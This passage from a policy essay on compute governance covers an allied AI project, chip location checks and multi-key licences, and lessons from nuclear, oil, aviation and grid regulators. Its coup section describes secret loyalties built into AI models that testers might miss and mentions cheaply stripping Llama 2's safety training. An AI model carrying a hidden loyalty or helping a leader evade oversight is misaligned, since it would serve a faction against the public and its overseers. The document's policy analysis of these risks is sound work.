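As a pilot, the partners would commit to buying the next generation of AI chips before it went on sale, build a cluster in the United States and train a model on it. If that went well, they would do the same with each new generation. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips to the project first, or only to it. Private labs could then join the project, build smaller models, or adapt the project's models. They would not have the hardware to train the largest models, though no law would ban them from doing so.

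Belfield ranks the allied project against a private one and a national one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. Companies do badly on safety because competition pushes them to release models quickly, and on security because in 2024 none could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone states. A national project could guard its secrets best, but other countries might fear a surprise attack and respond with threats or a race of their own. In an allied project, the allies would have to know when a large training run was coming, so it would be harder to plan such an attack in secret.

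The rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the financial argument behind them has weakened. Belfield expected clusters to become so expensive that almost no company could pay for one, but Anthropic alone has since signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing. The case for an allied project must now depend on safety and legitimacy.

The US government would control access. Belfield rejects voting because members could deadlock or outvote the United States, and he expects the US government to consult its partners and then decide. People in member countries could use the model over a network, or the project could give copies to licensed companies and agencies, under monitoring to prevent theft and dangerous retraining.

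An unhappy ally could complain or withdraw, but the American cluster it had helped pay for would remain. The Netherlands could still threaten to withhold chipmaking machines needed for the next cluster, and Taiwan could threaten to withhold chips. Britain and Canada could make no comparable threat. Belfield expects the inclusion of allies to protect against misuse, but that protection would come mainly from a few countries in the supply chain. One of them, Taiwan, relies on the United States for its defence.

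### How central control could threaten liberty

Sastry and colleagues warn that centralised control of compute could help those in power to suppress dissent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a more specific danger, that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. Applied to compute, the argument has four premises:

1. Compute becomes a major source of political and military power.
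2. The head of government controls most of it.
3. Advanced AI can replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
4. Courts and legislatures can't see how the government is using it.

If all four are true, a leader could ignore a lost election and nobody would be in a position to stop it.

Compute gives power because it can run a very large AI workforce. If 100,000 chips each ran ten AI workers, the total would be a million, about half the size of the US government's civilian staff. But those workers would also need good models and access to government systems, and a raid they planned would still need people or robots to carry it out. This power would probably appear in intelligence, hacking and administration well before it extended to physical force.

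The head of government doesn't control most compute in the United States today. Five companies own the bulk of it, and NAIRR's machines would be of little use in a coup. A single national project would give the head of government that control, and Belfield's project largely would too. A government can also direct compute it doesn't own. Belfield points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government require companies to fill its orders before anyone else's.

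Rulers have had to rely on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to take power partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An AI trained to obey one leader would not refuse, and Davidson and co-authors fear that someone could also build in a secret loyalty that testers would miss. This premise is the most speculative of the four, since no government can yet run an army or a police force without people. But a leader would only have to replace enough people with AI that the remaining loyalists could do the rest. AI could also make refusal more reliable. A general can look for soldiers willing to obey an illegal order, but if a model reliably refuses it, switching to another copy won't help.

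Secrecy can keep legislators and courts from overseeing a government cluster. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid much of its funding from Congress, the cabinet and even the vice president, according to Belfield. A cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be much harder to hide, but legislators could know it exists without knowing what instructions its models follow. Courts need someone to bring a case, and people rarely learn that a classified system has harmed them.

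The argument is strong against a secret national project but very weak against a research cluster that publishes a list of its users. Defenders of a state-led project reply that private owners pose a similar danger with less accountability. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and a lab can secretly keep its best model for itself. Davidson and co-authors list the leaders of AI companies among those who might attempt a coup. Belfield adds that only about four projects could compete at the frontier in 2024, so a single project would concentrate power that was already concentrated.

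But going from four to one removes the competitors who might notice and expose an abuse. Companies also lack armies, police and the power to imprison people, and a government can prosecute them. Belfield's own ranking puts a private project ahead of a national one for resistance to misuse. A partnership between the two could be worse than either, because the companies and the government would no longer be independent of each other, and the government would be policing its own partners.

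### Safeguards on the government's own use

The easiest safeguard is to publish who gets compute, as the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) already does. A government could also publish how much computing time goes to defence, policing and research without revealing individual military tasks. These figures would show a sudden shift towards policing if officials recorded the uses honestly.

The legislature could audit those records. Sastry and colleagues recommend internal inspectors general, along with whistleblower protection, judicial review and public reports. But a president can dismiss inspectors general. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is better protected because its head serves a 15-year term that the president can't cut short. Its auditors would need security clearances, help from engineers and access to the cluster's logs. They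 would usually find an abuse only after it had happened.

Splitting authority can prevent abuse. One agency could run the cluster while a separate body approved the largest jobs and any change to the models. Waiting for approval could do harm during a cyberattack, so emergency use would need its own short time limit. Two departments under the same president would offer little protection, because the president could replace both heads. The second body would have to answer to Congress or a court.

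*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI agents working for the government should refuse to break the law even when officials order them to. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers once provided by refusing orders, but a government can do a great deal lawfully. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models.

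Anyone who can retrain a model can also remove its refusals. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with $200 and a single GPU. A lawful-use rule would therefore also need the other safeguards, with an independent body approving any retraining and auditors testing the version the government actually runs.

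## Controls built into chips and who would hold the keys

An export licence or an audit works only if people tell the truth about where chips are and what they are doing. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip that reports on, limits or stops its use. It could let a regulator rely less on the owner's word, but everyone would have to rely more on whoever controls the feature. Once a chip has been exported, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can punish misuse but can't stop the chip from running. Some of these mechanisms would let a US official stop it remotely.

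### What a chip could do for a regulator

Most of the designs use cryptographic keys. A private key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. In a location check, the chip holds the private key and signs messages to prove which chip it is. With an operating licence, the regulator holds the private key, and the chip checks the regulator's signature before it runs.

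A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip isn't in China. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost under $1 million over several years.

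A meter would count the operations a chip performs. Regulators now get the compute total of a training run from the developer, and a meter could give them a second figure to compare with it. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but they are meant to help engineers find faults and were not designed to resist tampering by a dishonest owner.

With a renewable licence, a chip would work properly only while it held a valid signature. Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years.

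Ansari rated these ideas in April 2026 on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection visits, for comparison | Currently deployable | In use |
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D if built into hardware | Nvidia is starting to require a version from some customers |
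| Meter on the chip | Requires R&D | Fault-finding counters only |
| Renewable licence or off-switch | Requires R&D | Designs only |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative | No prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough chips. If work began in January 2027, meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

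### The checks that Nvidia and Congress have chosen

On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang's House interview, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds", young cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. It covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, fewer than half as many as SpaceX has in its Colossus 1 cluster.

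The customer installs a program that reads data from the chips but can't change their settings. Each chip signs a report on its state, and an Nvidia service compares the report with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, according to Nvidia's developer post. This signed check works on Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on the H100 or H200. The system estimates location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't said what will happen to a customer that doesn't comply.

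A location check doesn't identify the user, so a chip in Johor, Malaysia, passes no matter who is renting it. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global figure cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of check on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version doesn't force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had put the act into its draft of the annual defence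 bill. In early December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to keep the act in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has not yet passed the bill.

Under the committee's version, Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion, and it would choose the mechanism. It could accept on-site audits or legal attestations instead of location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office expects the work to take ten more staff and $12 million by 2031. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could prepare for them.

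This flexibility gives Nvidia a good reason to lobby Commerce again. An attestation, which is a company's own statement that its chips are where they should be, is easy to make and gives BIS very little information. Commerce must consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments but makes the decision itself, and critics already accuse it of neglecting chip smuggling. The Commerce Secretary could also waive some of the rules on the grounds of protecting American competitiveness, the argument Nvidia usually makes.

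Officials also depend on the industry to tell them what is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could of course meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026 makes his account more believable.

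Honest buyers could gain from good location checks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that such checks could reduce the pressure to restrict whole countries because of smuggling. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers to Malaysian customers, worries that the November export rules will end up "vilifying an entire region". He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that he would gladly adopt Nvidia's software if it helped his customers get approval.

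### Who would hold the keys

Nvidia already issues the certificates that authenticate its chips, and it decides through its own service whether each chip passes the check. It knows the chips best and could start quickly, but it could also overlook missing chips at a customer worth billions. If it controlled an off-switch, it could restrict lawful customers for profit. O'Gara and colleagues mention that chip companies could enforce their own terms of service, for instance against customers who link cheap gaming chips to train AI. They count this as a benefit, but those customers would have to buy more expensive chips. BIS has reason to distrust an enforcer that profits from sales, and foreign governments would distrust Nvidia because it has to obey American law.

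If the US government held the keys instead, it would gain new leverage over buyers. It can attach a price to an export licence once, as it did with the H20, but 90-day operating licences would let it ask for concessions four times a year, after the buyer has spent billions on a data centre. It could also threaten to disable an ally's chips during a trade dispute. Ansari thinks many states would find this unacceptable, and rates remote disablement "speculative" on political grounds even though it is technically plausible.

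China objected before any such switch was known to exist. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence. Beijing later responded to Nvidia's tracking software with a warning about security vulnerabilities, according to Parameter. China benefits if Nvidia's chips look unsafe, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese ones, but the worry is still reasonable. A buyer can't inspect the 80 billion transistors in an H100, and American researchers and politicians openly discuss such controls. Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install, which helps a little, but customers can't inspect the chip or Nvidia's own service in the same way.

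Several agencies could share the keys. A chipmaker would then have to win over more than one of them, but foreign buyers would see little difference if all the agencies answered to the same president. The US government tried something similar in 1993 with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that let officials decode messages. The government split each decoding key between an agency in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury. Researchers found serious flaws, and few people outside government wanted the chip. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites the episode to argue against any built-in government access.

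Sharing the keys among several states would do more to reassure foreign buyers. Ansari describes proposals under which chips would need approval from all or most of a set of governments. Each government could then demand a concession on another issue in return for its approval. Countries outside the group would probably see it as a cartel, and companies would worry about delays and about showing their plans to foreign officials.

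### Five signatures instead of one

Suppose five bodies hold keys, and each has a 0.1 probability of capture, independently of the others. Nobody has measured the real probability, so 0.1 is only an illustration. If any three signatures are enough for approval, a wrongful approval needs at least three captured holders:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

There are 10 ways to pick three holders out of five, and 5 ways to pick four. The risk is about 1 in 117, compared with 1 in 10 for a single key-holder.

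If each of five key holders independently has a 10% chance of being captured, requiring all five signatures cuts the risk of wrongful approval to 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But one captured holder can then block every approval, and the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

| Signatures required | Captured holders can approve | Captured holders can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
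| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures assume that all the captured holders want the same thing. If rival interests had captured them, they would find it harder to approve anything together, but any one of them could still block a decision that required unanimity.

The effect of a signature rule also depends on what the holders are signing. If they sign operating licences, a unanimity rule lets any one holder eventually stop the chip by refusing to sign. If they sign shutdown orders, the same rule protects the owner, because any one holder can keep the chip running by refusing. A system could sensibly require three signatures to renew a licence and four to revoke one early.

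The protection shrinks quickly when the holders depend on one another. Suppose three of the five are agencies under the same president, and there is a 10% chance that a chipmaker wins over the president, who then directs all three. If three signatures are enough, the risk of wrongful approval goes back up to 10%, the same as with one holder. If all five must sign, the risk is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 100,000 with independent holders.

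A shared supplier causes a similar problem. If all five holders store their keys in devices from one supplier, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw exposes every key, the risk under the three-signature rule roughly doubles, to 1.8%. Under unanimity it rises about a thousandfold, to just over 1%, and adding a sixth or seventh holder with the same device wouldn't bring it below 1%. Five holders with different suppliers who answer to different governments are therefore much safer than ten who share a supplier or a government.

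### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress had found bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than an American sentry. With the locks, the weapons could stay on allied bases while the United States kept control of their use. An export licence that the US government could renew or withdraw remotely would give it similar control over chips abroad.

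But the United States owned those weapons, whereas a cloud company in Malaysia has bought its chips. A data centre also loses money every hour that its chips are idle, while a host country loses nothing when a bomb stays locked, as it normally does. The locks guard against people lower in the chain of command but not against the president. Ansari compares shared control of training runs to the two-person rule, under which two officers must act together to launch a missile, but that rule doesn't guard against the president either, and both officers serve the same government.

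The Thor missiles stationed in Britain from 1958 to 1963 are a closer precedent for control by several states. A British officer held the launch key and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so either country could prevent a missile's use. That arrangement covered 60 missiles and two close allies, whereas shared control of chips would involve millions of chips and rival powers.

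Another nuclear example suggests that a lock's security depends on the people who run it. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that until 1977 the code for America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, because commanders worried more about delay than about unauthorised launch. The Air Force has denied this. An agency that thinks chip controls harm American business might run them just as laxly.

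### Privacy, security and vetoes

O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could help governments spy on people and could leak companies' trade secrets. A location check can reveal very little, because the regulator needs only a pass or fail result. Nvidia's software collects much more, including power use and how busy each chip is, which could show when a lab is training a new model. A separate check that collected only location would address most of this objection.

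Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. It calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and notes that its chips run in MRI machines and air-traffic radar. This is a strong argument against off-switches, since one stolen key might stop thousands of chips. Lawmakers could limit off-switches to the large AI chips in data centres, but hospitals rent computing there too. Longer licences would give operators more time to fix a mistake, but would also let a smuggled chip keep working for longer. The objection is weak against location checks, which can't turn anything off.

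Vetoes are harder to deal with. A holder can block a decision by refusing to sign or by not answering, and Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems. US export licensing treats a department's silence as consent, which prevents delay but lets a captured department help a company by doing nothing. If silence counted as refusal, the department could block a licence by doing nothing. A better rule might set a deadline, require written reasons for every refusal and let four of the five holders override the fifth.

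## What happened to regulators of nuclear power, offshore oil, aircraft and electricity

No agency has yet operated remote controls on AI chips, and the United States has licensed their export for only about four years. US regulators of nuclear power, offshore oil, aircraft and electricity have much longer records, including several disasters that led to official inquiries. Each of these regulators either had a second job that conflicted with safety or relied heavily on the companies it oversaw.

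### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran America's nuclear weapons programme. From 1954 it also had to promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within one agency. Walker and Wellock were both historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work.

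In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type engineers had little experience with, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure it could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners then voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before running the reactor. They refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

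Congress responded to the dispute in 1957 by making the committee's licensing reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor application. But the AEC's priorities changed little. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering much larger reactors, whose safety depended on emergency systems that would flood an overheating core with water. The AEC planned a test reactor to study accidents in which the core overheats, but diverted money from it to developing breeder reactors.

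Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 used a model reactor core nine inches long, while a real one is twelve feet. About 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped through the same break that had drained the model. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that the emergency systems would fail, but the results warranted a careful investigation. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld them, even from its oversight committee in Congress, and rushed out interim rules. Walker and Wellock think it wanted to avoid a public debate that could slow the licensing of new plants.

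Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission with the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, which gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and weapons and energy research to a separate agency. The NRC opened in January 1975, and the research agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the act, the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

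On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to melt. Very little radiation escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, nevertheless harshly criticized the NRC. It found that the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" had survived the split. Inspectors often failed to make independent checks, and the NRC relied heavily on the industry's own records.

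Critics made a similar complaint in 2002, after workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The Government Accountability Office (GAO 2004) called this the most serious safety issue for the commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. NRC staff had let the owner postpone an inspection by about six weeks. According to the trade magazine ENR, the agency's inspector general concluded that they did so largely because of the cost of a shutdown to the owner. The NRC replied that the inspector general's report was "seriously inaccurate and misleading".

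Others think the NRC has been too strict. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump noted that 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. He set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and told the NRC to consider economic benefits alongside safety, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

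The reactor count is weak evidence that the NRC caused the slump. The two new reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, got their licences in 2012 but did not start commercial operation until 2023 and 2024, mainly because of construction problems. The NRC also licensed several reactors that utilities abandoned or never began.

Changes since 2025 have undone part of the 1974 reform. In June 2025 Trump fired an NRC commissioner who had spoken out for the agency's independence, the first such dismissal in its history. More than 400 staff had left by March 2026, according to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*. ProPublica also obtained records of a meeting where an Energy Department official told colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". The Energy Department inherited the AEC's job of developing nuclear power, so the official was describing something close to the arrangement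 before 1974.

The NRC has proposed cutting its annual inspection hours by 40%, as Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency*. In November 2026, the agency published a rule that would narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had objected to the Detroit reactor seventy years earlier. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying the rule focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most". The rule may be reasonable on its own, but a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questions whether the NRC has properly assessed the combined effect of all its changes, which include 27 new rules.

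Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* cites AI's need for electricity as one reason to expand nuclear power. Demand for compute is therefore already putting pressure on a safety regulator in another industry.

The NRC's legal protection may not survive either. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. It exempted only agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The NRC hardly fits that description, because it licenses reactors. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, quote a Harvard specialist who points out that the ruling doesn't explicitly remove the protection of energy commissioners,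 so another lawsuit may have to settle that.

### Offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982 within the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and enforced safety rules on rigs. In the 2008 fiscal year it distributed about $23 billion, a record, from drilling and mining on federal land and in federal waters.

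On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. The explosion killed 11 men, and about 170 million gallons of oil spilled into the Gulf (NRDC's *Gulf Commission Says Systemic Changes Needed in Offshore Drilling*). A presidential commission blamed BP and its contractors, but also the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling. The MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). Bob Graham, a co-chairman of the commission, said the department's desire for money had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety" (ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*).

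Collecting revenue for the Treasury was only part of the MMS's problem, and separating that job from safety regulation would not have fixed the rest. The agency's funding stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary of the commission's findings by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. The MMS didn't have enough experts to challenge what the companies told it. Its rules did not require the pressure test that the rig's crew misread a few hours before the explosion. Some inspectors were also too close to the companies. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from the industry, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

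The Interior Department moved revenue collection to a different office in October 2010, and a year later it divided leasing and safety between two bureaus. The commission wanted a new agency for offshore safety, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*. Congress didn't create one. The commission's chairmen had complained about an earlier stage of the reorganisation because all the divisions still answered to the same senior official, and the two bureaus set up in 2011 also shared a boss.

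It is hard to tell how much the split improved safety. The new safety bureau issued stricter rules on preventing blowouts in 2016, but the next administration loosened them in 2019. The Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations and enforcement. No American offshore well caused a comparable spill in the decade after Deepwater Horizon, but such spills were also very rare before it.

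### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once had to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the promotional duty in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. When the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, it no longer had a formal dual mandate, but it had far fewer engineers than it needed. The law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work while Boeing controlled their pay and careers, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

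The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA left the plane in service while Boeing worked on a fix.

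After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff on the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy, and also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Business Jet Traveler describes several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to pass on safety information. In 2016, for instance, one raised concerns within Boeing but did not tell the FAA.

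In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. But company employees still do much of the checking, largely because it would be so expensive for the FAA to do it all. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

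In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. Nobody died, but accident investigators again criticised the FAA's oversight. The 2020 reforms were mostly about approving designs, so a factory error isn't a direct test of them. But this time the FAA grounded similar planes the next day and soon capped Boeing's production, which suggests the agency had become more willing to confront the company.

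### Electricity

For decades, American power companies wrote their own voluntary reliability standards through an organisation now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, partly because a utility had let trees grow into its power lines. Congress made the standards compulsory in 2005. In July 2006 FERC, the federal energy regulator, put NERC in charge of them, and NERC submitted 107 proposed standards, according to The Electricity Forum's *FERC proposes reliability standards, adopts penalty policy*. FERC initially approved 83 of them.

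In electricity, the conflict of interest is open, since industry experts draft the standards and power companies vote on them along with large customers and other groups. FERC's job is to stop the industry from being too easy on itself. Under the U.S. Code (2014), it can reject a standard and send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it can't write the text itself. FERC must also approve changes to NERC's procedures.

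FERC and NERC can both impose fines, which the 2005 law capped at $1 million per violation per day. FERC can review NERC's penalties, even small ones. In FERC's *Order on Review of Notice of Penalty* (2015), five commissioners considered a $52,000 fine against NextEra, one of the country's largest energy companies.

This arrangement can work quickly. After gunfire disabled 17 transformers at a substation in California in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security, and NERC met the deadline. The response to cold weather was much slower. In 2011, after a freeze in Texas and neighbouring states, staff from FERC and NERC recommended that power stations prepare better for winter. NERC settled for voluntary guidance, and FERC didn't order it to write compulsory standards, although it had the power to. In February 2021 another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million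 homes and businesses in Texas, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved compulsory winter standards that August, and they took effect in 2023.

### How well the comparison fits compute

The Commerce Department has a conflict much like the AEC's. It promotes American exports and, through BIS, restricts some of them. In July 2025 Trump also told it to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI systems, including the hardware. A separate export control agency wouldn't have that conflict, but the NRC and the FAA show that problems can remain after a dual mandate ends. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and some of its attitudes, and the FAA approved the MAX two decades after it lost its promotional duty.

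Boeing is the closest match for Nvidia. The United States has one maker of large airliners and one dominant designer of AI chips, so neither regulator can easily get a second opinion from a competitor. BIS also depends on Nvidia for technical knowledge, and would depend on the company more if it accepted Nvidia's location software as proof of where chips are.

Boeing, however, loses a great deal when its planes crash, so it has a reason to care about safety even when the FAA isn't checking. The MAX disaster cost it more than $20 billion. Nvidia has already been paid by the time someone smuggles its chips to a military laboratory, and it may never learn what the laboratory did with them. Prosecution or new export restrictions could hurt Nvidia, but only if the government finds out. Delegating checks to the manufacturer therefore looks riskier for chips than for aircraft.

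Offshore oil is a weaker comparison. The MMS handled about $23 billion in a year, far more than the duty on Nvidia's sales to China has raised. BIS doesn't collect that duty, so regulation is already separate from revenue collection, as the Interior Department arranged for offshore oil in 2010. But Trump negotiated payments from chip sales himself, and both BIS and the customs service answer to him. The oil spill commission's chairmen saw a similar weakness in the first reorganisation of the MMS.

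Because chips have military value, the Defense Department has a reason to oppose lax licensing. The MMS had no such powerful critic inside the government. But military value also gives officials a reason for secrecy, which made the AEC's mistakes harder to correct. The public learned of the AEC's doubts about the Detroit reactor because a commissioner told Congress, and of BIS's approvals for China because a committee chairman released the records. There may also be no visible disaster to expose a compute regulator's failures. A plane crash leads to an investigation within hours, but people outside a laboratory may never learn that smuggled chips helped it design a weapon.

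Chips also have much shorter useful lives than reactors. Nvidia brings out a new generation roughly every year, and big cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years. An 18-month review takes up 2.5% of a reactor's life if it runs for 60 years, but 30% of a chip's life if it is useful for five. Chipmakers would therefore have a much stronger case than the nuclear industry for complaining about delay. But a bad decision about chips does less lasting damage. A reactor in the wrong place may stay there for decades, whereas an H200 that BIS should have kept out of China in 2026 will be fairly unimportant by the early 2030s. The models trained on it could matter for longer, since anyone who has a copy can run them on newer chips.

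A more serious problem with the nuclear safety comparison is that the danger from a chip depends on how it is used. An inspector can find corrosion in a reactor's lid and order a repair, but inspecting a chip reveals very little about the danger, because the same working chip can recommend films or help to plan a cyberattack. Most AI chips do harmless work, so requiring a licence for every cluster would burden a great many companies in order to control a few. Limiting the rules to the largest clusters would avoid most of that burden. The electricity standards are similarly limited to the high-voltage network and large power stations, and don't cover the wiring in people's homes.

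Better software makes even a limit on cluster size hard to maintain. The 1945 Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and a modern plutonium bomb still needs several, so governments have been able to guard the same material for eighty years. The compute needed for a given AI ability, however, falls as software improves. If it fell to a third of its previous level each year, then after three years a regulator would have to watch clusters one twenty-seventh as large, and there are far more of those.

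## Who could oversee compute across borders

A reactor or an oil rig stays in one country, so one government can regulate it. An AI chip may have an American designer, a Taiwanese manufacturer, a Malaysian owner and a Chinese customer who rents it. A few governments decide who may have such a chip, because no international body does, and they do so under national laws that apply far beyond their borders.

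### National laws that apply abroad

The United States relies on its foreign direct product rule, under which a product made entirely abroad can need a US licence if its manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC needs machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and KLA, and nearly all chip designers use American software, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip made outside China.

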